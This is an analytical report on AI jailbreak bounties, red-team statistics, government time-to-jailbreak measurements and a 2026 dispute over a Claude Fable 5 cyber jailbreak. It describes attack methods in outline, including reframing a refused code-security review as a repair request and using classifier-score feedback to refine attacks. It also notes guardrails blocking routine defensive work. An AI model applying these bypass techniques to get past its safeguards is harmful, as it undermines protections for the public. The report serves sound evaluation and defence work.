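The case for secrecy is strongest for the prompts and completions. Anyone who reads a universal jailbreak can use it, at least until OpenAI fixes the gap, and one that works on GPT-5.5 might also work on another company's model. The completions could contain details that would help someone make a weapon. Publishing the questions could show readers which steps OpenAI's experts consider critical. It would also make the questions useless for later rounds, because entrants could prepare for them and a developer could train its model to refuse those questions. A confidential programme also lets OpenAI give biologists and jailbreakers more sensitive questions than it could use in a public contest.

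These reasons don't apply as easily to findings and communications. Suppose an entrant submits a prompt that gets the model to answer all five questions, and OpenAI rules that one answer wasn't detailed enough. The entrant can't publish the exchange, show the answer to an independent biologist or describe the disagreement. Because OpenAI decides who enters, sets the questions, grades the answers and controls what the public learns about the outcome, it might have no way to show that it ran the rounds fairly, even if it did.

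Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a system withstood a bounty because it was strong or because few people took part. OpenAI has not claimed that surviving a bounty proves its models are safe, so this objection applies mainly to readers who draw that conclusion themselves.

A narrower agreement could protect the dangerous material and still allow outside scrutiny. OpenAI could publish the number of entrants, queries and successful answers in each round, and let entrants describe a jailbreak in general terms once it has fixed the problem. Companies that run bounties on ordinary software often allow this. A jailbreak may be harder to fix permanently than a software bug, since a small variation can bring it back. That could justify a longer delay before entrants describe the technique, but not withholding the counts. OpenAI already publishes such counts for its own red-teaming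 of the same kinds of safeguards on the same subject.

### Red-teaming figures in the system cards

Before releasing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI paid or invited several groups to attack the two systems' biological safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, wrote in *Risky Business* that OpenAI's detailed system card for ChatGPT agent and its external red-teaming provided "valuable transparency". This praise can't apply to the bounty, because OpenAI published the card 12 days before bounty testing began.

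| Exercise | Testers | Effort | Reports | What OpenAI counted as serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, expert red-teaming | 16, with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Not given | 179 | 16 above an internal threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI | Not given | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities | None that beat every layer |
| GPT-5, API campaign | 19, with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 | 3 of practical use |
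| GPT-5, FAR.AI | Not given | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities | One possible full bypass, with poor answers |
| GPT-5, Gray Swan | Not given | 28,367 attempts | 277 | None of 60 reviewed |

The 16 experts who tested ChatGPT agent had all red-teamed OpenAI's models for biological risks before. Each chose one of OpenAI's rubrics and tried to score as highly as possible on it, and a subject expert guided the scoring. The testers submitted 110 sets of conversations they believed were unsafe. They also flagged 69 they thought were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious about harmless biology.

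Sixteen of the 179 submissions, about 9%, exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI reports that it either patched each one or decided, after reviewing it by hand, that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many it patched, so a reader can't tell how many of the 16 were real weaknesses and how many were false alarms from the rubrics.

For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 19 biologists to attack the model through its API. About half had experience red-teaming OpenAI's models, and the company chose the rest for their background in computational biology. They shared a Slack channel and could build on one another's discoveries. In about 380 hours, or 20 hours each, they reported 46 potential jailbreaks.

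OpenAI divides the total testing hours by the number of reports to get about 8.2 hours per report. Most reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged only three specific and actionable enough to be practically useful for bioweapons development, or about one per 127 hours. It adds that its classifier for the model's answers would have blocked all three, so the testers had no successes against the full set of safeguards. The effort figure can therefore be about 8 hours, 127 hours or no success in 380 hours, depending on what counts as a jailbreak. OpenAI graded the reports itself and didn't publish its standard for "practically useful".

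The claim that the classifier "would have blocked" the three reports also needs care, because the biologists had worked against a prototype of the monitoring system and OpenAI seems to have checked their results against the classifier afterwards. Nobody reports that the biologists had a chance to adapt these three attacks to the classifier. Anthropic's replays of old bounty prompts have the same limitation.

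The largest figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models. Its red-teamers made 28,367 attempts on ten rubrics and filed 277 reports that OpenAI considered high quality, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. Its classifier would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were false positives, answers that the automated rubric scoring had wrongly credited.

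In that sample, at least one report in 30 was a grading error. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 58 blocked answers contained anything useful. The other 217 reports could also include genuine bypasses. If the 60 had been drawn at random, finding no genuine bypass among them would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 5% across all 277, or roughly 14 reports. This estimate is rough because OpenAI took ten reports of each type, regardless of how common the type was.

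Two other GPT-5 campaigns compared it with an earlier model, OpenAI o3. In one, biologists tried to produce harmful conversations with both models and judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). In the other, they tried to fill in ten rubrics as completely as possible. The scores were similar, though o3 often revealed slightly more. These campaigns show that GPT-5 was probably somewhat safer than o3, but not how hard either was to jailbreak.

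OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people who weren't acting as expert jailbreakers. Contractors with science backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making biological threats, one with the agent and one with only a search engine and other ordinary resources. People with the agent averaged 50.5% on one quiz and 36.9% on the other, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% for people without it. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so a smaller benefit remains possible. The quizzes were also short, given that OpenAI expects attackers to persist for weeks.

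### Why these counts are not bounty results

Red-teamers testing ChatGPT agent could combine several conversations in a submission on a single rubric, whereas bounty entrants had to get ten answers from one prompt. The 16 submissions above the threshold therefore aren't 16 universal jailbreaks, and might not include any. The testers for GPT-5's API could also work together, while non-disclosure agreements may have prevented the bounty entrants who were bound by them from working with anyone outside their own team.

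The red-teamers' attacks also counted if they got past only some of the safeguards, so OpenAI could see from the reports which layer had failed. FAR.AI's three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent would probably have won nothing in a contest that rewards only complete success, though OpenAI could have paid a discretionary award. A count of prizes would also have left out FAR.AI's warning that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who compromised this monitoring might defeat the whole system.

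VentureBeat merged three of these exercises when it reported that 16 researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test ChatGPT agent and found seven universal exploits. The 16 people were OpenAI's own experts, and the card gives no hours for them. The 40 hours were FAR.AI's. The UK AI Security Institute found the seven universal attacks over four rounds, with access to information that the public doesn't have. Readers of the merged version would think that 40 hours had been enough to find seven universal jailbreaks.

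OpenAI published fewer figures for GPT-5.5's biological safeguards and didn't give the number of testers, hours or reports. It reported that sustained attacks by experts could make the model itself fail, but that its classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks and the final version blocked all the serious ones it had verified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, assessed the model with the biological filters switched off. It found stronger guardrails than in OpenAI's previous leading model, but it didn't systematically test jailbreaks and was unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

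For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. This figure can't be compared with red-teamer hours, and it doesn't measure robustness unless it is reported with the number of jailbreaks found and the quality of the answers they produced.

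## Government testers and the time needed to find a universal jailbreak

Readers of a bounty's results have to guess how skilled the participants were and how hard they tried. Government testing removes some of this guesswork. The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, employs specialists who attack one company's system after another and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak.

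By December 2025, the AI Security Institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by then, but it doesn't say how many its testers had tried to jailbreak.

The institute calls an attack universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to a given model, but sets no minimum share of requests that must succeed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the institute, Xander Davies (2025) described such an attack as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information during a project that takes many exchanges with the model. His description is close to the threat model behind Anthropic's bounties.

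### The published times

The AI Security Institute reported its times as four comparisons.

| What the institute compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes, with a publicly known attack | Over 7 hours, with a new attack | About 40 |
| Recent models from two companies, biological requests | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
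| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes, not biological | 5 hours, biological | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes, open-weight | 5 hours, closed | 15 |

The five-hour figure in the second row comes from Davies, because the institute's chart gives only the tenfold gap. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an attacker can train away its refusals and run it without any classifier.

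The longer time is five hours in three of the comparisons, possibly because all three used the same well-defended model. If so, those three figures are a single measurement.

The AI Security Institute doesn't say which models it tested, how many questions it used, or what access the testers had to each system. The companies' own accounts show that this access matters a great deal.

It isn't entirely clear whether the 10 minutes and the seven hours measure one person's work or a team's elapsed time. A caption in the institute's report attributes both times to "an expert red-teamer", which suggests individual work, but the text also refers to the time taken by "our team", and Davies spoke of how long it took "us". If the seven hours were a team's elapsed time, five people working together throughout would have put in 35 hours.

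The definition of success also varies. For the first row, the institute measured how often the model complied with requests it should have refused. The rate was 98% for the older system and 89% for the newer one. A model that gives a sourdough recipe with an oven temperature of 90°C, which is too low to bake the bread, has still complied. The institute warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

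For the other three rows, the testers had to get information nearly as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. This is a higher standard than Anthropic's usual pass mark, which is half the detail an unguarded model gives. The institute says its universal jailbreaks generally reach this accuracy, but it published only compliance rates for the first pair.

### What the fortyfold rise compares

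The first row is the institute's main evidence that safeguards have improved, but its two times measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes covers finding and applying an attack that was already public, and the seven hours covers developing a new one. Nobody knows how long it would have taken to invent an attack on the older system from scratch. If it would have taken an hour, the time needed to invent an attack rose about sevenfold, and the rest of the increase came from public attacks no longer working.

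A public attack makes a system easier for real attackers to break, so 10 minutes is a fair measure of the older system's weakness at the time. But if someone publishes the seven-hour attack on the newer system, the next person may also need only minutes, until the company fixes the weakness.

Each time is also a single measurement, so luck could have affected it. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break and an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of work. The chance that the second system takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then 1/(1 + *r*). For a ratio of 42 (seven hours against 10 minutes), that is 1 in 43, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A gap of at least tenfold would occur in one of 11 such comparisons on average. A system that took seven hours can't be ranked above one that took five, because equally strong systems would produce a gap at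 least that large about 42% of the time.

The two systems may have come from different companies. Recent models from two companies differed tenfold in the second row, so a difference between companies could account for a large part of the fortyfold rise. The institute chose the pair as an example of progress, and it acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and requests one measures. Computer Weekly reported that the time had risen from minutes to several hours "across multiple model generations", which suggests a trend, but the comparison covered only one pair of systems.

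Davies, who called time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", said that his team also developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. The published rise would therefore understate how much harder the systems became to jailbreak. If the team's methods had become twice as fast over the six months, the newer system would have taken 14 hours with the old methods, and the rise would have been more than eightyfold. The newer system's lower compliance rate also suggests that the rise is understated, because raising it from 89% to the older system's 98% would presumably have taken more work.

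The choice of requests could have raised or lowered the figure. Both tests used biological requests, but the institute doesn't say whether the list was the same. It found that safeguards can be uneven even within one subject, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A new list with fewer of these easy requests would add hours even if the safeguards had stayed the same.

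The institute has separately tested whether safeguards improve simply because models become more capable. It compared attack results from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan with each model's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much work companies put into them. Competitors attacked AI agents in many situations, so the results don't directly explain the seven hours, but they fit the gap between biological and other requests to the same model, since its capability was the same for both.

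### What the companies gave the testers

OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the institute in posts published on the same day in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK testers began attacking its biological safeguards in May 2025 and kept attacking them through the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

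| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Prototypes that were not public | Several early versions, then the latest systems |
| Models with fewer protections | Versions with some guardrails removed | Everything from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal rules | Guidance on biological misuse | Prohibited requests and evaluation criteria |
| View inside the classifiers | The monitoring model's written reasoning | The classifiers' scores |
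| Known weaknesses | Not mentioned | Documented vulnerabilities |
| Account bans | Switched off | Not mentioned |
| Contact with staff | About weekly | Daily during critical phases |

Bounty entrants had almost none of this, and Anthropic didn't report showing them classifier scores.

The UK testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described faults in the classifiers, and others described faults in the surrounding product that let harmful content pass in or out without triggering any check. Anthropic discounted this second kind of fault in its 2024 bounty. OpenAI fixed such faults as part of the same work, which suits a test of the whole system.

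OpenAI says real attackers wouldn't have this access. It reports that, by the end of the work, a universal attack that got past every layer needed sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of warnings during its development. An ordinary user who set off that many would probably lose the account, so a time measured with bans switched off could be much shorter than the time a real attacker would need. For example, if developing an attack triggered 300 warnings and the company banned accounts after ten, the attacker would need 30 accounts, and the company would have 30 chances to notice a pattern. OpenAI published neither number, so readers can't do this calculation for a real attack.

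The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Anthropic's classifiers, but no CAISI figure for hours to a universal jailbreak appears to be public. Its best-documented work with OpenAI concerned a different kind of security. In July 2025, CAISI testers combined two software flaws in ChatGPT agent with an attack on the model itself, which let them take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These results do not show how long the biological safeguards would hold.

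### Why a few testers can find what a crowd misses

Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage system that entrants had missed. The companies' publications on government testing suggest several reasons why this could happen.

Feedback may matter most. An entrant in a bounty learns that the classifiers blocked a prompt, but not by how much. A tester who can see the score knows whether each change has brought the attack closer to getting through. The difference is like that between an ordinary combination lock and a faulty one that clicks whenever a dial is in the right position. A lock with eight dials and four positions on each has 65,536 combinations, and trying them one by one takes about 33,000 attempts on average. With the clicks, someone can set the dials one at a time in at most 32 attempts. Real classifiers give less clear signals, but even a weak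 signal removes a lot of blind searching.

Testers can also divide the problem into stages. Anthropic let them develop an attack against an unprotected model first and then refine it as they added layers of defence. An entrant facing the finished system has to beat every layer at once and can rarely tell which layer stopped a failed attempt.

A crowd's hours also include more repeated work than one team's. Many participants in the 2024 bounty must have spent their first several hours trying the same familiar attacks and learning the same lessons separately, and the estimated total counts all of those hours. A small team does this work once and uses what it learned in later tests, including those for other companies. The seven hours include little of that earlier learning, so the published time is closer to the extra time an experienced team needs for one more attack than to the total time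 needed to develop the ability.

Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that started from a weaker jailbreak and improved it step by step until it became universal. An earlier jailbreak from the testers, which disguised harmful exchanges in an encoding, led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of patching the one attack. Anthropic concludes that bounties bring many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while specialist teams find complex attacks that need deep technical knowledge.

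The effects of skill and access are hard to separate. FAR.AI's testers are specialists too, and they found only one possible way past all of GPT-5's safeguards. The UK testers repeatedly found universal attacks on OpenAI's safeguards, but they worked for months, saw the monitor's reasoning and attacked earlier versions. The comparison suggests that skill alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show which of the other advantages mattered most. A company could measure the effect of seeing classifier scores by timing the same team on two comparable systems, with the scores visible on only one. Neither company has reported such a test.

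Any extra access testers have makes a published time conservative, since an outsider without it would probably need longer. A long time is therefore useful evidence that a system is hard to jailbreak, but published times are less useful for predicting how soon an outsider will succeed. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its expert took, but it hasn't published a measurement of the difference.

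### Hours to a cyber jailbreak in 2026

The institute's clearest figure for a named model is the six hours its testers needed to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5, as reported by The Decoder. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, expert red-teamers found the jailbreak, which drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided and also worked in multi-step agentic use. Neither article gives the team's size or specifies whether one person did all six hours of work.

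This is a broader success than a set of single answers, because an agent has to keep cooperating through a long task. But OpenAI supplied the test queries, so the result covers the areas it had chosen to protect. The result also doesn't directly measure the quality of the help, since a forbidden answer to a hacking request can still fail to work.

OpenAI gave the institute a version of GPT-5.5 representative of the one it planned to launch, and another with fewer refusals for measuring its hacking ability. After the testers reported the jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI later changed. The final version might take much longer to break, or a small variation on the same attack might still work.

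In 2025 the institute reported a time of 10 minutes for requests outside biology, but it didn't name the model or say whether those requests were about hacking. Comparing that figure with the six hours therefore doesn't show that cyber safeguards have caught up. The later result does show that long attack times are no longer confined to biology.

The institute still breaks the systems it tests, even though attacks take longer. Citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent reports that the UK testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones.

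A real attacker would also face account-level checks. For an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described a system that adds up each account's risk over time, issues strikes and sends serious cases to expert reviewers. People who often use the riskier cyber functions have to verify their identity. The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak doesn't show how well these checks work unless they are switched on during testing and someone counts how often the testers are caught.

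### The institute's principles for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* appeared in February 2025, ten months before the published times. It asks developers to go through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, which attackers they have to stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that limit who can use the system and those that keep the protection working over time.
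3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming or automated attacks, and have third parties collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism and consider publishing a redacted version.

The first step matters most for deciding what counts as a successful jailbreak. If safeguards must stop a beginner from getting a usable sourdough recipe, then an attack succeeds when a beginner could bake from the answer. A rubric score or compliance rate is then only a substitute for that test, and the developer should show how well it matches. The institute's own comparison of 98% and 89% compliance does not meet this standard, as the institute partly acknowledges in the caption.

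Stating which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop would also settle much of the argument over testers' access. If a company claims to stop lone non-experts, it can reasonably treat a jailbreak found by a government team with access to classifier scores as a warning about what might come. If it claims to stop well-resourced groups, the same jailbreak is much closer to a direct failure. The institute recommends stating these assumptions beforehand, which keeps a company from deciding after a jailbreak that the attacker was unrealistic.

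The principles are looser on effort. Red-teaming of either the whole system or one component counts as evidence, and the five steps set no minimum number of hours and no unit for counting them. A developer could therefore follow all five and still report hours that can't be compared with another company's. The institute followed up in May 2025 with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

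In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organisation GovAI found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare between models. It recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. The second measure would fill a gap in the institute's first comparison, which gives times and compliance rates but doesn't measure how good the answers were.

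They also recommend a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model, since the same model may come with different safeguards for different customers. OpenAI already varies the safeguards on GPT-5.5, letting approved security professionals apply for versions with fewer cyber restrictions. The six-hour figure can't apply to all of these versions, and an attacker who gained access to an approved account might not need a jailbreak for some of the same requests.

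## The June 2026 dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

Bounty organisers decide in advance what counts as a success, but in June 2026 Amazon, Anthropic and the US government had to judge a jailbreak without an agreed standard. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

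Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that passed risky requests about hacking or biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only these safeguards separated the two products, so the dispute was over how much it mattered that somebody had bypassed them.

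### Testing before the launch

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testers tried to make the guarded model complete whole hacking jobs, such as exploiting a flaw or taking over a target system. Anthropic chose jobs its earlier models could usually do, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill. Anthropic called a jailbreak task-specific if it unlocked one job and universal if it unlocked most or all of them.

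| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
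| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser and did several simpler jobs |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of jobs, against 57% on Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic estimated the effort in the public bounty at "on the order of 1,000 hours". Its launch announcement, which ITPro quoted, gave the figure as "over 1,000 hours", and CyberScoop then reported 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5. But entrants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, behind the same classifier and a slightly different probe. The private bounty did use Fable 5, but Anthropic concedes that its short duration and identity checks limited the number of attempts. Entrants also had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after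 a block.

On 12 June, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had spent "thousands of hours in total" and none had found a universal jailbreak. That is correct by Anthropic's own definition, but the UK institute's usual definition requires only that an attack work across a range of malicious requests. The attack the institute developed within hours got the model to answer requests about both finding and exploiting flaws. The institute didn't call that attack universal, and it warned against treating its interim times as a measure of robustness.

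### From Amazon's report to the order

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what Amazon's researchers had found. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call that had been scheduled on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

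At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said publicly that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The reporting doesn't show that Jassy asked for or expected export controls.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, without details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived shortly after 5 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use either model. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

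The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post found that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. It also reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

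Anthropic was also challenging the administration in court over a Pentagon contract dispute, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. Because the order may have had several motives, it is poor evidence of how seriously officials took the jailbreak.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who previously worked on security at Microsoft and has advised the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report, and she has said that Anthropic isn't paying her. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, she explained that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix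 the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned only the model finding flaws.

Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be much the same thing. A programmer tests a fix by trying what the flaw used to allow and confirming that it now fails. The same script works as a simple attack on an unpatched copy.

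Amazon hasn't discussed its dealings with the government, so most public detail about the report comes from Anthropic and a reviewer Anthropic chose. Their description may be accurate, but officials have explained the administration's reading of the report only in brief remarks.

### Breadth, harm or gain

The parties were answering different questions about the finding.

| Party | Question | Answer |
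|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Can users get information that would help in a cyberattack? | Yes |
| The administration | Can someone get past the safeguards on a model this capable? | Yes, and Anthropic didn't take it seriously enough |
| Anthropic | How much does the method unlock, and can other models do the same? | Very little, and they can |
| Katie Moussouris | Is this help that defenders need? | Yes |

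Anthropic slightly changed its description of the jailbreak's breadth. On 12 June it called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". On 30 June it described three grades of jailbreak. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, a narrow harmful one unlocks something specific, and a minor one only unlocks requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which Anthropic blocks as a precaution. It graded every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far as minor.

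How broad the method was depends on whether one counts the code it works on or the kinds of task it unlocks. Asking for a repair would presumably work on many different pieces of code, but it unlocked only one kind of task. In the public challenge of February 2025, Anthropic had similar trouble deciding how much a method could change between questions and still count as the same method.

Anthropic has better evidence on gain. It tested other models on the flaws Amazon reported, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration.

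These tests show that Amazon's examples were easy. They show less about what the method could do with hard ones, because weak and strong models perform alike on easy tasks. A better test would use tasks on which the underlying model, Mythos 5, far outperforms weaker models. For example, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 with a bypass scored close to 88% on that test, the administration would have been right to worry, whereas a score of about 9% would mean the bypass had exposed nothing new. Anthropic concluded that the method revealed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

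An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws hardly matters. The safeguards on a far stronger model had failed once, on a simple rewording, and officials had no assurance that they would hold on something harder. The worry is reasonable, but it sets a demanding standard, because experts keep finding jailbreaks for every guarded system they test. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

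A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a second complaint, that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. This criticism of the company's response could be fair even if the jailbreak was trivial.

Jassy's concern is the hardest for Anthropic to answer by comparing Claude Fable 5 with other models. If he was worried about all models, learning that GPT-5.5 could do the same would give him more reason to worry.

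Moussouris thought the requests were ones a defender would make and that the model was working as intended. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris wrote that the signatories were sure the disruption wasn't worth it "whatever the paper says". Their signatures are therefore good evidence that defenders valued the model, but not an independent check of Amazon's finding.

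### Why hacking requests are harder to score than weapons questions

In the biology bounties, a fuller answer is a worse breach because few people have a legitimate reason to ask the target questions in full. But hospital staff and a criminal gang can both need to know where the hospital's software is weak. Anthropic wrote that the difference is context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't reliably check either from a conversation.

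The harmless part of a request is also difficult to separate from the rest. When a model repairs code, for example, anyone who compares the two versions can see where the flaw was.

In a post after the model's return, Anthropic sorted hacking-related requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
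| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, or finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Amazon's test fits three of these rows. Asking for a repair is benign, the flaws the model found were low-risk because other models could find them, and writing code to exploit one is high-risk. Unlike its rule on finding flaws, Anthropic's rule on writing exploits doesn't depend on what other models can do. Under Anthropic's own categories, the classifiers should therefore have blocked the exploit demonstration, even though Haiku 4.5 could write it too. This fits poorly with the "minor" grade, although the code may have been so simple that Anthropic didn't regard it as a real exploit.

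Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a reworded version. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding and debugging requests, but gave no false-positive rate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

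Anthropic therefore blocked what it had described as routine defensive work. In a later post, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails", arguing that flaws still exist when a model's safeguards make them harder to find.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software security has a common standard for rating the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Jailbreaks had no equivalent, and Anthropic blamed this for some of the confusion in June. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

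Four scores determine a jailbreak's level. The score for gain over existing tools falls if the model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could tell from the right ones. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero for breadth. The effort score counts only the work needed once the attacker has the technique, so a method that is very hard to discover can still be rated very easy to use.

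On this scale the Amazon finding would probably score CJS-0, because weaker models matched it and a zero for gain ends the scoring. The score would stay the same even though the technique was easy to find, which would otherwise count heavily, and might work on many pieces of code. The scale in effect adopts the question Anthropic argued was the right one in June. Amazon helped draft the scale, which suggests that the choice wasn't purely self-serving on Anthropic's part, though Amazon hasn't said publicly how it would score its own report.

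Because the score measures gain over existing tools, it can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found it just before then would have been severe, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. Similarly, if a competitor released an equally skilled model without safeguards, the score of any Fable 5 jailbreak would drop towards zero, even though attackers would be better equipped than before. This is sensible for deciding whether to recall one product, but a government couldn't use it to judge how dangerous the available models are together, which is closer to what Jassy raised with Bessent.

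The draft is not binding, and Anthropic invited other developers and governments to help revise it. Anthropic has said it will use the scale to decide how fast to respond, with immediate countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks and round-the-clock monitoring of reports. Its two posts about the scale don't specify payments for each level in the HackerOne programme for Fable 5. Paying by severity would change what entrants look for, because a narrow jailbreak that exposed a critical flaw in common software could earn a large reward, whereas Anthropic's biology bounties pay most for breadth.

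## How far automated graders can be trusted

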